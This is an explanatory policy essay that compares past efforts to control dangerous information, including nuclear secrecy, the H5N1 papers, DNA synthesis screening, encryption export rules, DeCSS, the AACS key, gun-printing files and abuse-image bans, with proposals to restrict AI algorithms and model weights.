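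Secrecy about weapon design cannot explain why so few countries built nuclear weapons. The Livermore physicists showed in the 1960s that a small, able team could design a weapon without access to the secrets, and Libya had a design but did not build a bomb. Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons, such as Germany and Japan, chose to rely on American protection and joined a treaty that forbids them to make any. International inspectors check that such countries do not divert uranium or plutonium, which is feasible because there are limited quantities to measure and few places to look.

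But secrecy and the shortage of material are hard to separate, because producing the material also takes knowledge. The commission asked the four companies to stop work on centrifuges, and the 2001 decision concerned a method of separating isotopes. Khan's most damaging knowledge was also about enrichment. Secrecy about enrichment seems to have mattered more than secrecy about the bomb itself, because it helped keep the material scarce. A country that obtained these secrets still had to buy or make thousands of precise parts. Iran acquired centrifuge drawings and components in 1987 but did not announce its first successful enrichment with a working group of centrifuges until 2006.

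Nuclear weapons spread slowly even though governments could not have kept every bomb design secret. A design is small, easy to copy and impossible to recall, and outsiders can rediscover it. The weapons still spread slowly because people who had a design could not use it with ordinary means. The argument about AI tends to treat as one the claim that a design cannot be kept secret and the claim that people who have it can use it with ordinary means.

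### Are chips the new uranium?

Mark and Scher write that if chips are "the fissile material of the future", then algorithmic advances are the nuclear science. They regard the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, and several later proposals would copy parts of it. They also cite Szilard's campaign as an early example of scientists protecting the public, and quote Quist's account of the graphite measurement in support. If Park and colleagues are right about German graphite, that example is weaker than it looks.

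The formula fits today's largest models reasonably well, because the method is of little use without advanced chips. It also suggests that the most valuable secret is how to make those chips. This is the closest equivalent of Khan's centrifuge knowledge, because a country that had it could escape controls on buying chips.

The comparison is weaker where algorithms affect the amount of hardware needed. Better training methods keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs, whereas no improvement in bomb design lets a country do without fissile material. Keeping AI methods secret may therefore protect the hardware barrier, which gives a government more reason to keep them secret. But if the methods leak, the barrier becomes lower for everyone.

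Chips are also harder to monitor than weapons material. Companies sell them in huge numbers for ordinary business. Libya's suppliers had to send centrifuge parts by ship, but a developer can rent chips in another country and use them over a network. Only the company that owns the chips is then in a good position to see what they are being used for.

The formula leaves out the trained model. A country that steals a bomb design must still produce its own fissile material, and one that steals a bomb has only that bomb. Someone who steals a model's weights can skip the training and make as many copies as they like. Nuclear history has no equivalent to the spread of LLaMA, a trained model that people were running at home within days.

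AI researchers are also in a different position from the physicists of 1940. Breit could control American publication on fission by writing to a handful of journal editors, and he succeeded in June 1940, the month France fell. AI researchers can post their own papers online, and those at competing companies in different countries have no common enemy to give them a reason to stop. Many of them would probably recognize Joliot's reasons for refusing to stop publishing in 1939, which were that others would publish anyway and take the credit and the money.

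Mark and Scher concede that the computing and physical barriers to developing AI are much lower than those to building nuclear weapons, and that the necessary materials may become widely available. They conclude that the government would need a robust classification scheme and could hardly monitor compliance without one. The Atomic Energy Act offers little evidence that such a scheme would be enough, because fissile material has always been hard to obtain while nuclear secrecy has been in force.

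## What happened when biologists tried to withhold dangerous results?

Biologists have rarely tried to withhold dangerous results. In the best-known attempt, an American government panel asked journals to leave out the methods, but the journals published the work about six months later.

Biology is more like software than nuclear physics is, because a pathogen's genome is a short text and using it requires no material as scarce as plutonium. An influenza genome has about 13,500 letters. At 2 bits per letter, it takes up 3.4 kilobytes, far less than a full description of a training method. Such a genome is a clear case of what Bostrom calls a data hazard.

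The tools for using the text have also become cheaper. According to America's National Human Genome Research Institute, reading one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. Companies that make DNA to order charged several dollars a letter around 2000 and now often charge less than ten cents.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1, a strain of bird flu, rarely infects people, but by February 2013 it had killed 364 of the 615 people with confirmed infections. Nearly all of them had caught it from poultry, and the virus did not pass easily between people. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had reached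 a similar result by a different method. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to the American journal *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to the British journal *Nature*.

Nobody accused either team of breaking a rule. Fouchier had even sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, according to Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who helped to develop the code, in an interview in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a 2013 Congressional Research Service briefing for American legislators, reports that NIH did not realise the results could help an attacker until the researchers had submitted their manuscripts.

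White House security staff saw the manuscripts and raised the alarm. The health department then consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, from CIDRAP's news service at the University of Minnesota, reports that people involved called the recommendation a first for the life sciences.

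The editors agreed to consider the cuts only if health researchers who needed the missing details could still get them. The American government started to design a system for this, but somebody would have to decide who qualified, store the information and stop recipients from passing it on. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* points out that no authority was able and willing to make those decisions, because one laboratory was in the Netherlands and one journal was international. Flu researchers also depend on virus samples from countries with outbreaks, which share them under an international agreement in return for a share of the benefits. Some of those countries might have stopped sharing if Americans had kept the results to themselves. In February 2012 a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting of flu and public health experts recommended publication in full.

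The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term, and that knowing which mutations to look for might help health officials watch for a pandemic. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling", and that existing surveillance was too slow to make much use of the data.

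It is hard to tell how much the outcome depended on new evidence and how much on the lack of a workable alternative. One author had clarified that the altered virus was less deadly than early reports implied, and the board members had heard a classified briefing that outsiders can't assess. But according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), they also learned at the meeting that the government still had no system for restricted access. If they had voted to withhold the details, the people best placed to use them against a pandemic would have had no official way to get them.

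*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused either paper. The editors of *Nature* said they would not again consider cutting key details from a paper or showing them only to selected readers. The dispute did prompt leading flu researchers to agree in January 2012 to stop this kind of work for 60 days, but the moratorium lasted a year.

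### What the law could reach

The American government had funded both projects but could not order either journal to leave anything out. Each tool available in 2012 covered a different part of the problem.

| Instrument | What it could reach | What it could not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from the board | Authors and editors willing to cooperate | Anyone who refused |
| Conditions on research grants | Work paid for by the American government, preferably before it began | Private work, or work that only other governments funded |
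| Classification | Information that the American government owned or controlled | A foreign laboratory's own results |
| European export licence | Technical information about listed viruses leaving the European Union | Unlisted viruses and, at least on paper, publication within the Union |

Grant conditions were the most practical of these options for the federal government. Just before the board's March meeting, it issued a policy that required agencies to look for dangerous projects among those they funded. NIH checked 785 projects that used the listed pathogens and toxins, and judged ten to be of concern, seven of them on influenza. But the federal government paid for only about 53 percent of basic research in the United States and 39 percent of applied research. Reviewing papers before publication could also cause universities to lose the exemption from export controls that openly published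 research normally has.

Many Dutch officials wanted to block Fouchier's paper but had no law for it, so they turned to European export rules meant to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. These rules were the only instrument that carried penalties, and Fouchier could have faced up to six years in prison for sending the manuscript to *Science* without an export licence. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April 2012.

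The Erasmus Medical Center then sued, arguing that the rules exempted basic research and information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a Dutch court ruled for the government. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), the court held that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal" and so went beyond basic research. It also held that scientists could not decide for themselves whether the exemption covered their work. Fouchier said the ruling would not affect his plans for H7N9, a newer strain of bird flu, because it was not on the European list.

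In the summer of 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam set the judgment aside without deciding whether the government had been right. The judges reasoned that the centre had nothing to sue over because it already had its licence. That October the Dutch health minister told parliament that the licensing system was still in force and that researchers must check before publication whether they need a licence (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD)*, 2015).

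After three years of litigation over a paper that anyone could read, the main legal question was still open. Van der Bruggen thought that a scientist who published in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, even though readers abroad would have the article within minutes. As far as he knew, neither court had dealt with digital publication. Fouchier had also announced his first results in Malta before anyone mentioned a licence.

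### Three other decisions

In October 2005 scientists published the last parts of the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people, and described a live reconstruction of it. They argued that the work would help others to recognise dangerous strains and find targets for vaccines and drugs. The techniques were not new. The journal *Science* had already consulted senior government health officials when the health secretary, Michael Leavitt, insisted at the last minute that the NSABB review the work. The board approved it unanimously. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, maintained that he could and would have published the research whatever the board decided, because it was not classified.

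Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy, whose call for "relinquishment" McGinnis had disputed, called the decision extremely foolish in the *New York Times*. No misuse has come to light in the two decades since. This is only partly reassuring, because the sequence remains public while the tools for using it improve. Reviewers in 2005 had to guess what readers would be able to do with it in 2025, even if they could judge what was possible at the time.

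David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA they had ordered from a company. They had no American grant; Tonix, an American drug firm, paid for the work in the hope of developing a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics replied that safer vaccines already existed and that the paper would guide anyone who wanted to recreate smallpox, which the world had eradicated by 1980. Two leading journals rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after the journal's committee on dual-use research decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. Reporters had already revealed the main result in July 2017. Tonix has continued to develop the vaccine, and there is no public sign that anyone has used the paper to make smallpox.

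The botulinum decision is the one clear case in which authors withheld a sequence. In October 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin. They left out its genetic sequence because they believed that no existing antitoxin worked well against it, and they intended to release the sequence once there was an effective one. Federal scientists published the genome of the bacterium at the end of 2014. Tests published in 2015 showed that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin.

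The sequence went unpublished for a little over a year because the researchers wanted to withhold it and few people had the bacterium, which had come from one sick infant. But without the sequence or the strain, other laboratories could not easily check the alarming claim that had justified the secrecy, so it probably took longer to discover that the claim was wrong.

### Screening orders for DNA

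Someone who has only a published sequence must still obtain the DNA, and most laboratories buy it from specialist companies. This gives biology a control point that does not depend on secrecy. A company can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences, check that the customer is a genuine laboratory, and ask for an explanation or refuse to make the DNA. Several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to run both checks. Its members have claimed to hold about 80 percent of the world market.

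The remaining suppliers are a gap, because screening is mostly voluntary and costs money. Members can also make mistakes. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that, in a test the FBI had approved, they placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 sent the DNA. The researchers did not intend to assemble the virus, and the pieces alone are not a virus. Still, the result suggests that many companies were checking less carefully than customers and governments assumed. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA without a supplier seeing the order, so screening happens only if the manufacturer has built it into the machine.

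In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Science* that AI tools had opened another gap, because they could redesign known toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. The researchers worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. They warned the software's developers before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work.

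The paper leaves out the riskiest data and code. A non-profit organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds them and decides which applicants may see them. The American government could not set up a similar arrangement in 2012. It may have been easier this time because the researchers planned it before publication, and because the withheld material was useful mainly to a fairly small group of people who work on screening.

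Lawmakers have been slow to make screening compulsory. A 2024 American framework required institutions with federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department require all suppliers to screen, whoever the customer is. The European Commission proposed its own mandatory rules in December 2025. Such laws would require careless domestic suppliers to screen, but a buyer could still look abroad for a supplier that doesn't.

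### American policy since May 2025

Trump's order of 5 May 2025 dealt mainly with experiments. It required agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, and it suspended federally funded research of this kind in the United States until a new policy was ready. The term covers work that could make a pathogen more harmful in specified ways. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer.

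The new policy, meant to replace one that the Biden administration had written in 2024, was due within 120 days, but officials missed the deadline. Meanwhile, scientists complained that they could not tell which experiments the order covered. Officials also had 180 days to propose ways of governing research that receives no federal money, a gap that the horsepox project had exposed.

American policy has thus moved towards stopping dangerous experiments before they produce results to suppress. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge, had argued for part of this approach in *H5N1*. She thought the funding agency should have noticed the danger of the bird flu projects long before the researchers wrote them up. She wanted an independent commission to advise on such work from the start, because an agency that has paid for research has an interest in seeing it published. Early review can also miss dangers,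 since nobody can be sure what an experiment will find. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice unexpectedly made a mouse virus that could overcome vaccination.

### Leaving pathogen data out of AI models

Biological AI models learn from genomes or proteins much as language models learn from text, and some can propose new sequences. Developers can try to keep a model from learning about dangerous pathogens by leaving their sequences out of the training data. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, did this with Evo 2, an open-weight model released in February 2025. It excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and reported that the model performed poorly on them as a result. Epoch AI found safeguards of any kind in only about 3 percent of the 375 biological models it surveyed.

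The omission is easy to undo, at least in part. In November 2025 James Black, Jassi Pannu and colleagues reported that they had trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people. The model became better at predicting the sequences of related viruses it had not seen, but it did only slightly better than chance on one test more relevant to misuse. Designing a working pathogen would take much more than restoring some of the missing knowledge.

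The filtered language models that O'Brien and colleagues tested seemed to hold up better, though the two studies measured different abilities. Anyone who wants to train a biological model on the omitted viral genomes can download them from public databases, so leaving out public data can do little more than make misuse harder.

Unpublished data may be easier to control. Scientists cannot tell from a genome alone how well a virus spreads or how sick it makes people. They have to measure those traits in the laboratory, and a model would need many such measurements to learn what produces them. In 2025 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that existing data were inadequate for training a model to design a new pandemic virus. In February 2026 Pannu and other researchers proposed in *Science* a system of five "Biosecurity Data Levels". Most biological data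 would stay open, and the strictest controls would apply to new data that link a pathogen's sequence to its most dangerous traits. The system would need laboratories in many countries to sort their data the same way, and the researchers have no power to compel them.

### What carries over to an AI algorithm

Several features of the biological cases apply directly to AI. The dangerous text is short, and the people who produce it work in many countries and can choose among many journals or post it themselves. The rules on publication are mostly voluntary. Officials tend to notice a problem after the work is complete and some colleagues have heard about it. They then need to settle who may see the full version and who decides, which they couldn't settle in 2012. AI companies have an advantage, because a company that never meant to publish a method doesn't need an outside body to restrict access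 to it.

Biology has physical barriers that AI largely lacks. The Congressional Research Service notes that someone with Fouchier's methods would still have needed further knowledge and skill to repeat the work. The Dutch minister gave the difficulty of making an effective weapon as one reason an attack was unlikely. Much of that skill comes from practice in the lab, like the tacit knowledge of bomb designers. A programmer with a training method also needs skill, but can copy working code, run it and correct mistakes in hours. Biologists need living cells, reagents and often animals, and a failed experiment can set them back weeks.

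The most dangerous pathogens must also be kept in licensed places. American laboratories that hold them must register with the government and undergo inspections. Canada required the highest level of containment for research like Fouchier's, which limited the work to a few sites without censoring it. AI research has no comparable sites, and the nearest equivalent is a large data centre.

Companies that rent out chips are roughly comparable to DNA suppliers. Both sell something that a person with a dangerous DNA sequence or algorithm may need to use it, and both can check their customers. Checking is easier for the DNA supplier, since it must read the sequence to make it. A cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses, but often cannot tell what it is for.

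The board's draft report of November 2012 set out four signs that a bird flu result might need restricted publication: the potential harm is substantial, it could come soon, defences are lacking, and a reader would need little further information and only readily available skill and equipment. These signs apply reasonably well to AI. Today's methods for training the largest models don't show the last sign, because few readers have the chips. A method that worked on a home computer would, and using it wouldn't require ordering DNA or growing a virus.

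## Why did governments lose control of encryption code, and have bans on other files worked better?

The American government lost control of encryption mainly because home computers could run it and companies everywhere wanted to sell it. Bans on other files have not removed every copy either, but some have kept the files out of the products and websites most people use.

Encryption controls are the closest precedent for restricting an AI algorithm. A cipher is a method that fits in a few pages, and anyone with a working program can use it without uranium, laboratory skill or a cluster of chips.

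### Ciphers as munitions

During the Cold War, the United States treated encryption as military equipment. The State Department's Munitions List, which also covers tanks and missiles, included software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information" (quoted in Mark and Scher). Americans could use any cipher at home but needed a licence to export one. An unlicensed export could bring ten years in prison and a $1 million fine.

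The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the licences and could tolerate weak ciphers. From 1992 companies could get quick approval for products with 40-bit keys. An eavesdropper with a hundred computers, each testing a million keys a second, could try all 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) of these keys in about three hours. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so the same computers would need about 10^23 years to try every 128-bit key.

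In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a software engineer in Colorado, finished PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt email with the public-key method RSA. He hurried because a Senate bill urged makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could read messages. Friends posted the program on American bulletin boards and internet discussion groups, and people abroad soon had copies.

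Zimmermann had designed the first version's cipher himself, and it turned out to be weak. PGP 2.0, which came out in September 1992, used a Swiss cipher with 128-bit keys. Volunteers in New Zealand and Europe did much of the work and released it from Europe. American law restricted exports of encryption but not imports, so this arrangement avoided the licence rules.

The Customs Service began investigating Zimmermann in early 1993. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining their decision. They would have had trouble proving that he had exported anything, since other people had uploaded PGP. During the investigation, it became the best-known encryption program in the world.

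The government also had to decide what counted as an export. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could freely export a textbook containing the printed source code of several ciphers, but not a floppy disk with the same code. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later Zimmermann's company exported a newer version as more than 6,000 printed pages, and about 70 volunteers in Europe spent a little over 1,000 hours in total scanning them back into a working program.

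In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a way for the government to recover the keys. In January 2000 the Commerce Department dropped most of the remaining export controls. After one technical review, a company could sell products with keys of any length to most of the world, and anyone could post public source code online after telling the government where it was.

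### Why the controls failed

Cheap computers made the other causes possible. RSA had been public since 1977, but few people then owned a computer, and early home machines were too slow to run it comfortably. Ordinary users couldn't easily use it until PGP came out in 1991. Until then, the shortage of computers did much to limit encryption, as the cost of chips now does for the largest AI models.

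As foreign suppliers offered more encryption, American rules covered a smaller share of the market. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999. The German government paid for work on a free replacement for PGP. In December 1998 the United States persuaded 32 other countries to control mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits, but the agreement exempted software in the public domain. In October 2000 the American government chose a cipher designed by two Belgians as its new encryption standard.

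Commercial demand probably decided when the government gave up. Shops and banks wanted to do business online, and software companies had to make a strong version of each product for Americans and a weak one for everybody else. In August 1995 a French researcher broke a message encrypted by the weak version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations, most of them idle machines at his institute and two universities. American companies could then tell Congress that foreign customers had good reason to buy elsewhere, and by 1999 a majority of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the rules.

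In 1993 the American government had offered companies an alternative, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while officials kept copies of the keys. Few customers wanted a product that the government could unlock, and foreign customers had even less reason to buy one.

The lawsuits mattered less than their fame suggests. Two professors, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, persuaded appeal courts that the First Amendment's protection of free speech could cover source code. But the court withdrew its ruling for Bernstein, and Junger won his only in April 2000, after the government had relaxed the rules. The cases were also about publishing code, so even a complete victory might not have let Netscape sell a browser with strong encryption in Germany, which was what the companies wanted. The lawsuits did make it harder for the government to defend a rule that business already opposed.

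By the NSA's standards, the controls partly worked. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and for most of the 1990s that meant 40-bit keys outside North America. The government lost control of copies in 1991 but kept some control of everyday use until about 2000. Those nine years were valuable to an agency that wanted to read a large amount of foreign traffic, but they would have helped little against a program that one person could use to cause a disaster.

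The policy also did lasting damage to Americans' security. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-strength keys, and that an attacker could make modern browsers use them.

Encryption mostly helps defenders, so it is a poor comparison for a dangerous AI algorithm. A person who encrypts her bank details is harder to rob and doesn't threaten anyone else's account. Criminals and spies use encryption too, but wider use makes most people safer. If cheap computers had instead made ciphers easy to break, and volunteers had been giving away programs to do it, banks and software companies would presumably have demanded controls instead of lobbying against them. The government would still have had trouble stopping people from copying the programs, but it would have had much less reason to give up.

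### A program for unlocking DVDs

In the 1990s, film studios protected DVDs with a scrambling system that used 40-bit keys, which were short enough for American companies to export easily at the time. In October 1999, a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, and two people he knew only online released DeCSS, a program of about 60 kilobytes that unlocked the discs.

Eight studios sued Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, for posting DeCSS on its website. They sued under the DMCA, the law behind Meta's takedown requests, which also bans distributing tools for breaking copy protection. A federal judge in New York ordered Corley to remove the program and to stop linking to sites that had it. An appeals court upheld the order in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). It accepted that code can convey ideas, but upheld the order because of what the program made a computer do.

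The order applied to Corley and people acting with him, but hundreds of other websites had already copied the program. Other programmers wrote new versions. Two people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shortened one to 472 bytes, less than half a page. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, collected versions in many forms, including a plain English description, to argue that a court could not separate the program from speech about it.

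In California the organisation that licensed the scrambling system sued Andrew Bunner and others for revealing a trade secret. In January 2000 a judge ordered them to take the program down. The state's supreme court held in 2003 that free speech did not automatically rule out such an order. But in February 2004, after the organisation had dropped the case, an appeal court dissolved the order. It found that so many people had posted the program by January 2000 that there was probably no secret left to protect.

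The studios won an important precedent against Corley but never stopped DeCSS from spreading. In Norway, courts acquitted Johansen twice in 2003, reasoning that he could lawfully unlock discs he had bought. VideoLAN, a French group of volunteers, still distributes code that does the same job as DeCSS.

Companies with American offices and bank accounts had to be more careful. In 2004 a federal judge stopped 321 Studios from selling a popular DVD-copying program, and the company closed that summer. In 2009 another judge stopped RealNetworks from selling one. The DMCA kept easy copying out of mainstream American software for years, even though anyone could find a free program with a few minutes of searching. The export rules had a similar effect on browsers.

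### Sixteen bytes

The film industry protected high-definition discs with a stronger system, AACS. In February 2007 a member of an online forum found one of its keys, which was 16 bytes long, or 32 characters when written out. In April the organisation that ran AACS began sending DMCA notices to websites that had published the key.

Digg, a site where users voted on news stories, deleted posts containing the key. On 1 May its users filled the front page with more of these posts, and that evening Digg's founder announced that the site would stop deleting them. A Google search for the key found about 9,400 pages that afternoon and nearly 300,000 the next morning. By the end of the week the BBC reported almost 700,000. People also put the key on T-shirts and in songs.

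Most of these people were objecting to the idea that a company could forbid them to write down a number, and had no film to unlock. The notices therefore increased copying of the key far more than use of it, and someone who needed it in March could already have found it on the forum. But the case shows how a weak legal threat can turn an obscure secret into an attention hazard, and how a short text makes it easy for thousands of people to join in.

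The industry could change the key on future discs, a remedy that a government would not have against a leaked algorithm. But a company in Antigua was selling software that could unlock those discs before they reached the shops.

### Gun-printing files

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company run by Cody Wilson, published files for the Liberator, a 3D-printable single-shot pistol. Users downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told Wilson that he might have broken the export rules for munitions. He removed the files, but copies were already on file-sharing sites. After a long lawsuit the Trump administration agreed in 2018 to let him publish again, but several states tried to stop him.

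New Jersey went furthest. That July its attorney general threatened legal action unless Defense Distributed stopped offering the files to people in the state. The company took them off its website and for several months mailed customers the files on USB drives and memory cards instead. In November, according to the Richmond Journal of Law and Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), the state made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital instructions that could program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part.

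Defense Distributed has published its files online again since 2020. It now denies access to people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence and to anyone outside the United States, according to the court opinion attached to its *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026). The New Jersey law has therefore changed what one well-known company does, but it has not had that effect on anonymous designers, who release files through sites that do not check where visitors live. A designer in Germany, where gun laws are strict, helped create the FGC-9, a semi-automatic carbine, and published the design in 2020. Rebels in Myanmar have since built and fought with it.

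On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, rejected Defense Distributed's challenge to the law. The judges held that the First Amendment covers computer code only when someone uses it to communicate ideas, and that the company had not explained what its files communicated or even which of them the law restricted. The company had declined a lower court's invitation to add these details.

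Everytown Law, a group that supports gun control, presents the ruling in *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* as confirmation that states may restrict files that print guns. This goes further than the ruling, because the judges dismissed the case without deciding whether such files could count as protected speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that technology companies gained from the ruling, because the court accepted that some code is protected.

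In August the company asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that the federal appeal courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code (Defense Distributed, 2026). The docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey at first chose not to respond, then filed an answer on 25 November after the justices asked for one. At the start of December the docket showed no decision on whether the Court would take the case.

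Other governments have kept adding laws. California widened its rules in October 2025 to cover people who knowingly help others make guns illegally, including by distributing the code. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed that manufacturers build 3D printers that block gun printing. This would move the control from the file to the machine, much as compute governance does for AI. New South Wales in Australia made possession of the gun files alone a crime in 2015, with a maximum sentence of 14 years.

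### The strongest counterexample

Child sexual abuse images are easy to copy, but governments have restricted them more successfully than any other kind of file in wide circulation. Most countries punish people for making or distributing them, and more than 170 have joined a 2000 United Nations protocol that requires them to ban both. Many countries also punish possession alone. Britain made possession a crime in 1988 and extended its law to realistic computer-made images in 1994, according to Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

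A ban on possession solves a problem that Corley's opponents had, which is that a ban on distribution lets everyone who already has a file keep it. Banning possession makes every existing copy a risk to its owner. When Britain banned possession of certain other pornographic images in November 2026, the Ministry of Justice advised that possession is a continuing act, so people had to delete images they had saved before the law began, as IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* explains. The state cannot check that everyone obeys, but it no longer needs to prove who sent the file to whom.

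Platforms do much of the enforcement by matching files. Changing a single pixel completely changes an image's ordinary digital fingerprint, so it no longer matches. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, tolerates small changes. It shrinks an image, removes the colour, divides it into a grid and measures how the brightness varies within each square, producing a list of 144 numbers. Resizing or compressing the image changes these numbers only slightly, so a platform can compare them with a database and flag a close match.

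American law requires platforms to report the child sexual abuse images they find but not to search for them, though the largest companies search anyway. New British regulations require certain services to send reports to the National Crime Agency, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*. Hardly anyone spreads these images as a protest, the way people spread the AACS key, and no legitimate company has a commercial reason to want them.

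### How far does this limit circulation?

Measurements suggest that laws and platforms have pushed child sexual abuse images out of mainstream parts of the internet, though nobody can count the copies. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes these images, says that Britain hosted 18 percent of the known material in 1996 and has hosted less than 1 percent since 2003. Much of that drop came from sites moving to other countries. Chad Steel, an American researcher, found that web searches for the material fell by 67 percent in about a year after Google and Microsoft began blocking results in 2013. Some searchers may have stopped looking, and others may have gone elsewhere.

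Many people still have the files. A 2014 study by Janis Wolak and colleagues monitored one file-sharing network for a year and found about 245,000 American computers sharing known images, or roughly one for every 1,300 people. Fewer than 1,000 of those computers shared a hundred or more of the files. The police could therefore reduce the supply considerably by concentrating on the small group who shared the most, but only until others replaced those people.

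The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a guess that a ban on publishing AI algorithms would deter 99.9 percent of people. One computer for every 1,300 people is close to the remaining 0.1 percent. Most of the other 1,299 had no interest in the material, so the law explains only part of the low rate. Even at that rate, there were almost a quarter of a million such computers on one network in one country.

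Matching has not ended the circulation of known files either. Facebook reported in 2021 that more than 90 percent of the material it had found over two months was the same as, or very similar to, material it had reported before. Copies of six videos made up more than half. This shows that matching catches many copies and that people keep uploading more. The number of reports is a poor measure of how much material is circulating, because it rises when platforms search harder and falls when they encrypt messages and can no longer see them.

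Enforcement also takes a large and permanent effort. A detective told The Guardian that police in England and Wales arrest around 1,000 people a month for online child sexual offences and that the number was rising significantly, according to UA.News' *Britain bans possession of some extreme pornography*. A ban on an AI algorithm would need fewer arrests if fewer people wanted it, but the police would have to find nearly everyone who had it if one person could use it to cause a catastrophe.

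File matching would only partly work for AI. A platform could recognise an exact copy of a model's weights, and perhaps a compressed one. Further training would change many of the weights, although researchers can sometimes still identify the original model. A training method is much harder to match, because people can describe it in different words or rewrite the code, as programmers did with DeCSS.

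### Comparing the cases

The table sets the restrictions side by side.

| File | Approximate size | Who wanted it | Was possession a crime? | Did other countries agree? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGP and similar encryption | Hundreds of kilobytes | Businesses, private users, criminals | No | Partly, and with exemptions | Copies spread at once; strong encryption became standard after 2000 |
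| DeCSS | 60 kilobytes, later under 500 bytes | Film fans, Linux users, protesters | No | Partly; Norway acquitted its author | Copies stayed available; American companies avoided the code |
| AACS key | 16 bytes | A few film fans, then many protesters | No | Barely tested | Takedown notices multiplied the copies |
| Gun-printing files | A few megabytes | Hobbyists, gun-rights activists, rebels, criminals | In some places, such as New South Wales | Little | Copies stayed available; one known publisher screens its visitors |
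| Child sexual abuse images | Kilobytes to gigabytes | Offenders | In many countries | Widely | Legitimate platforms remove known files; hidden circulation continues |

Size does not explain the pattern. Every file in the table is small enough to send over a home connection. Abuse videos can be much larger than the other files, but a single abuse image may be no larger than PGP, and platforms remove known images as well as videos. Laws against possession might explain part of the pattern, but the one clear success also had broad agreement among other countries and almost no public support for the people breaking the law. Five cases are too few to show which of these factors matters most.

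The success of a ban probably depends heavily on demand for what it bans, and demand for a dangerous AI algorithm could be low or high. An algorithm useful only for causing harm would have few open defenders, and companies would have good reason to help the police. But a method that could train a dangerous system cheaply would probably also be the cheapest way to train a useful one. Businesses would want it, as they wanted encryption, researchers would want to study it, and some governments would want it for themselves. A ban on such a method would face more resistance than the law on abuse images does, even if the ban had strong public support.

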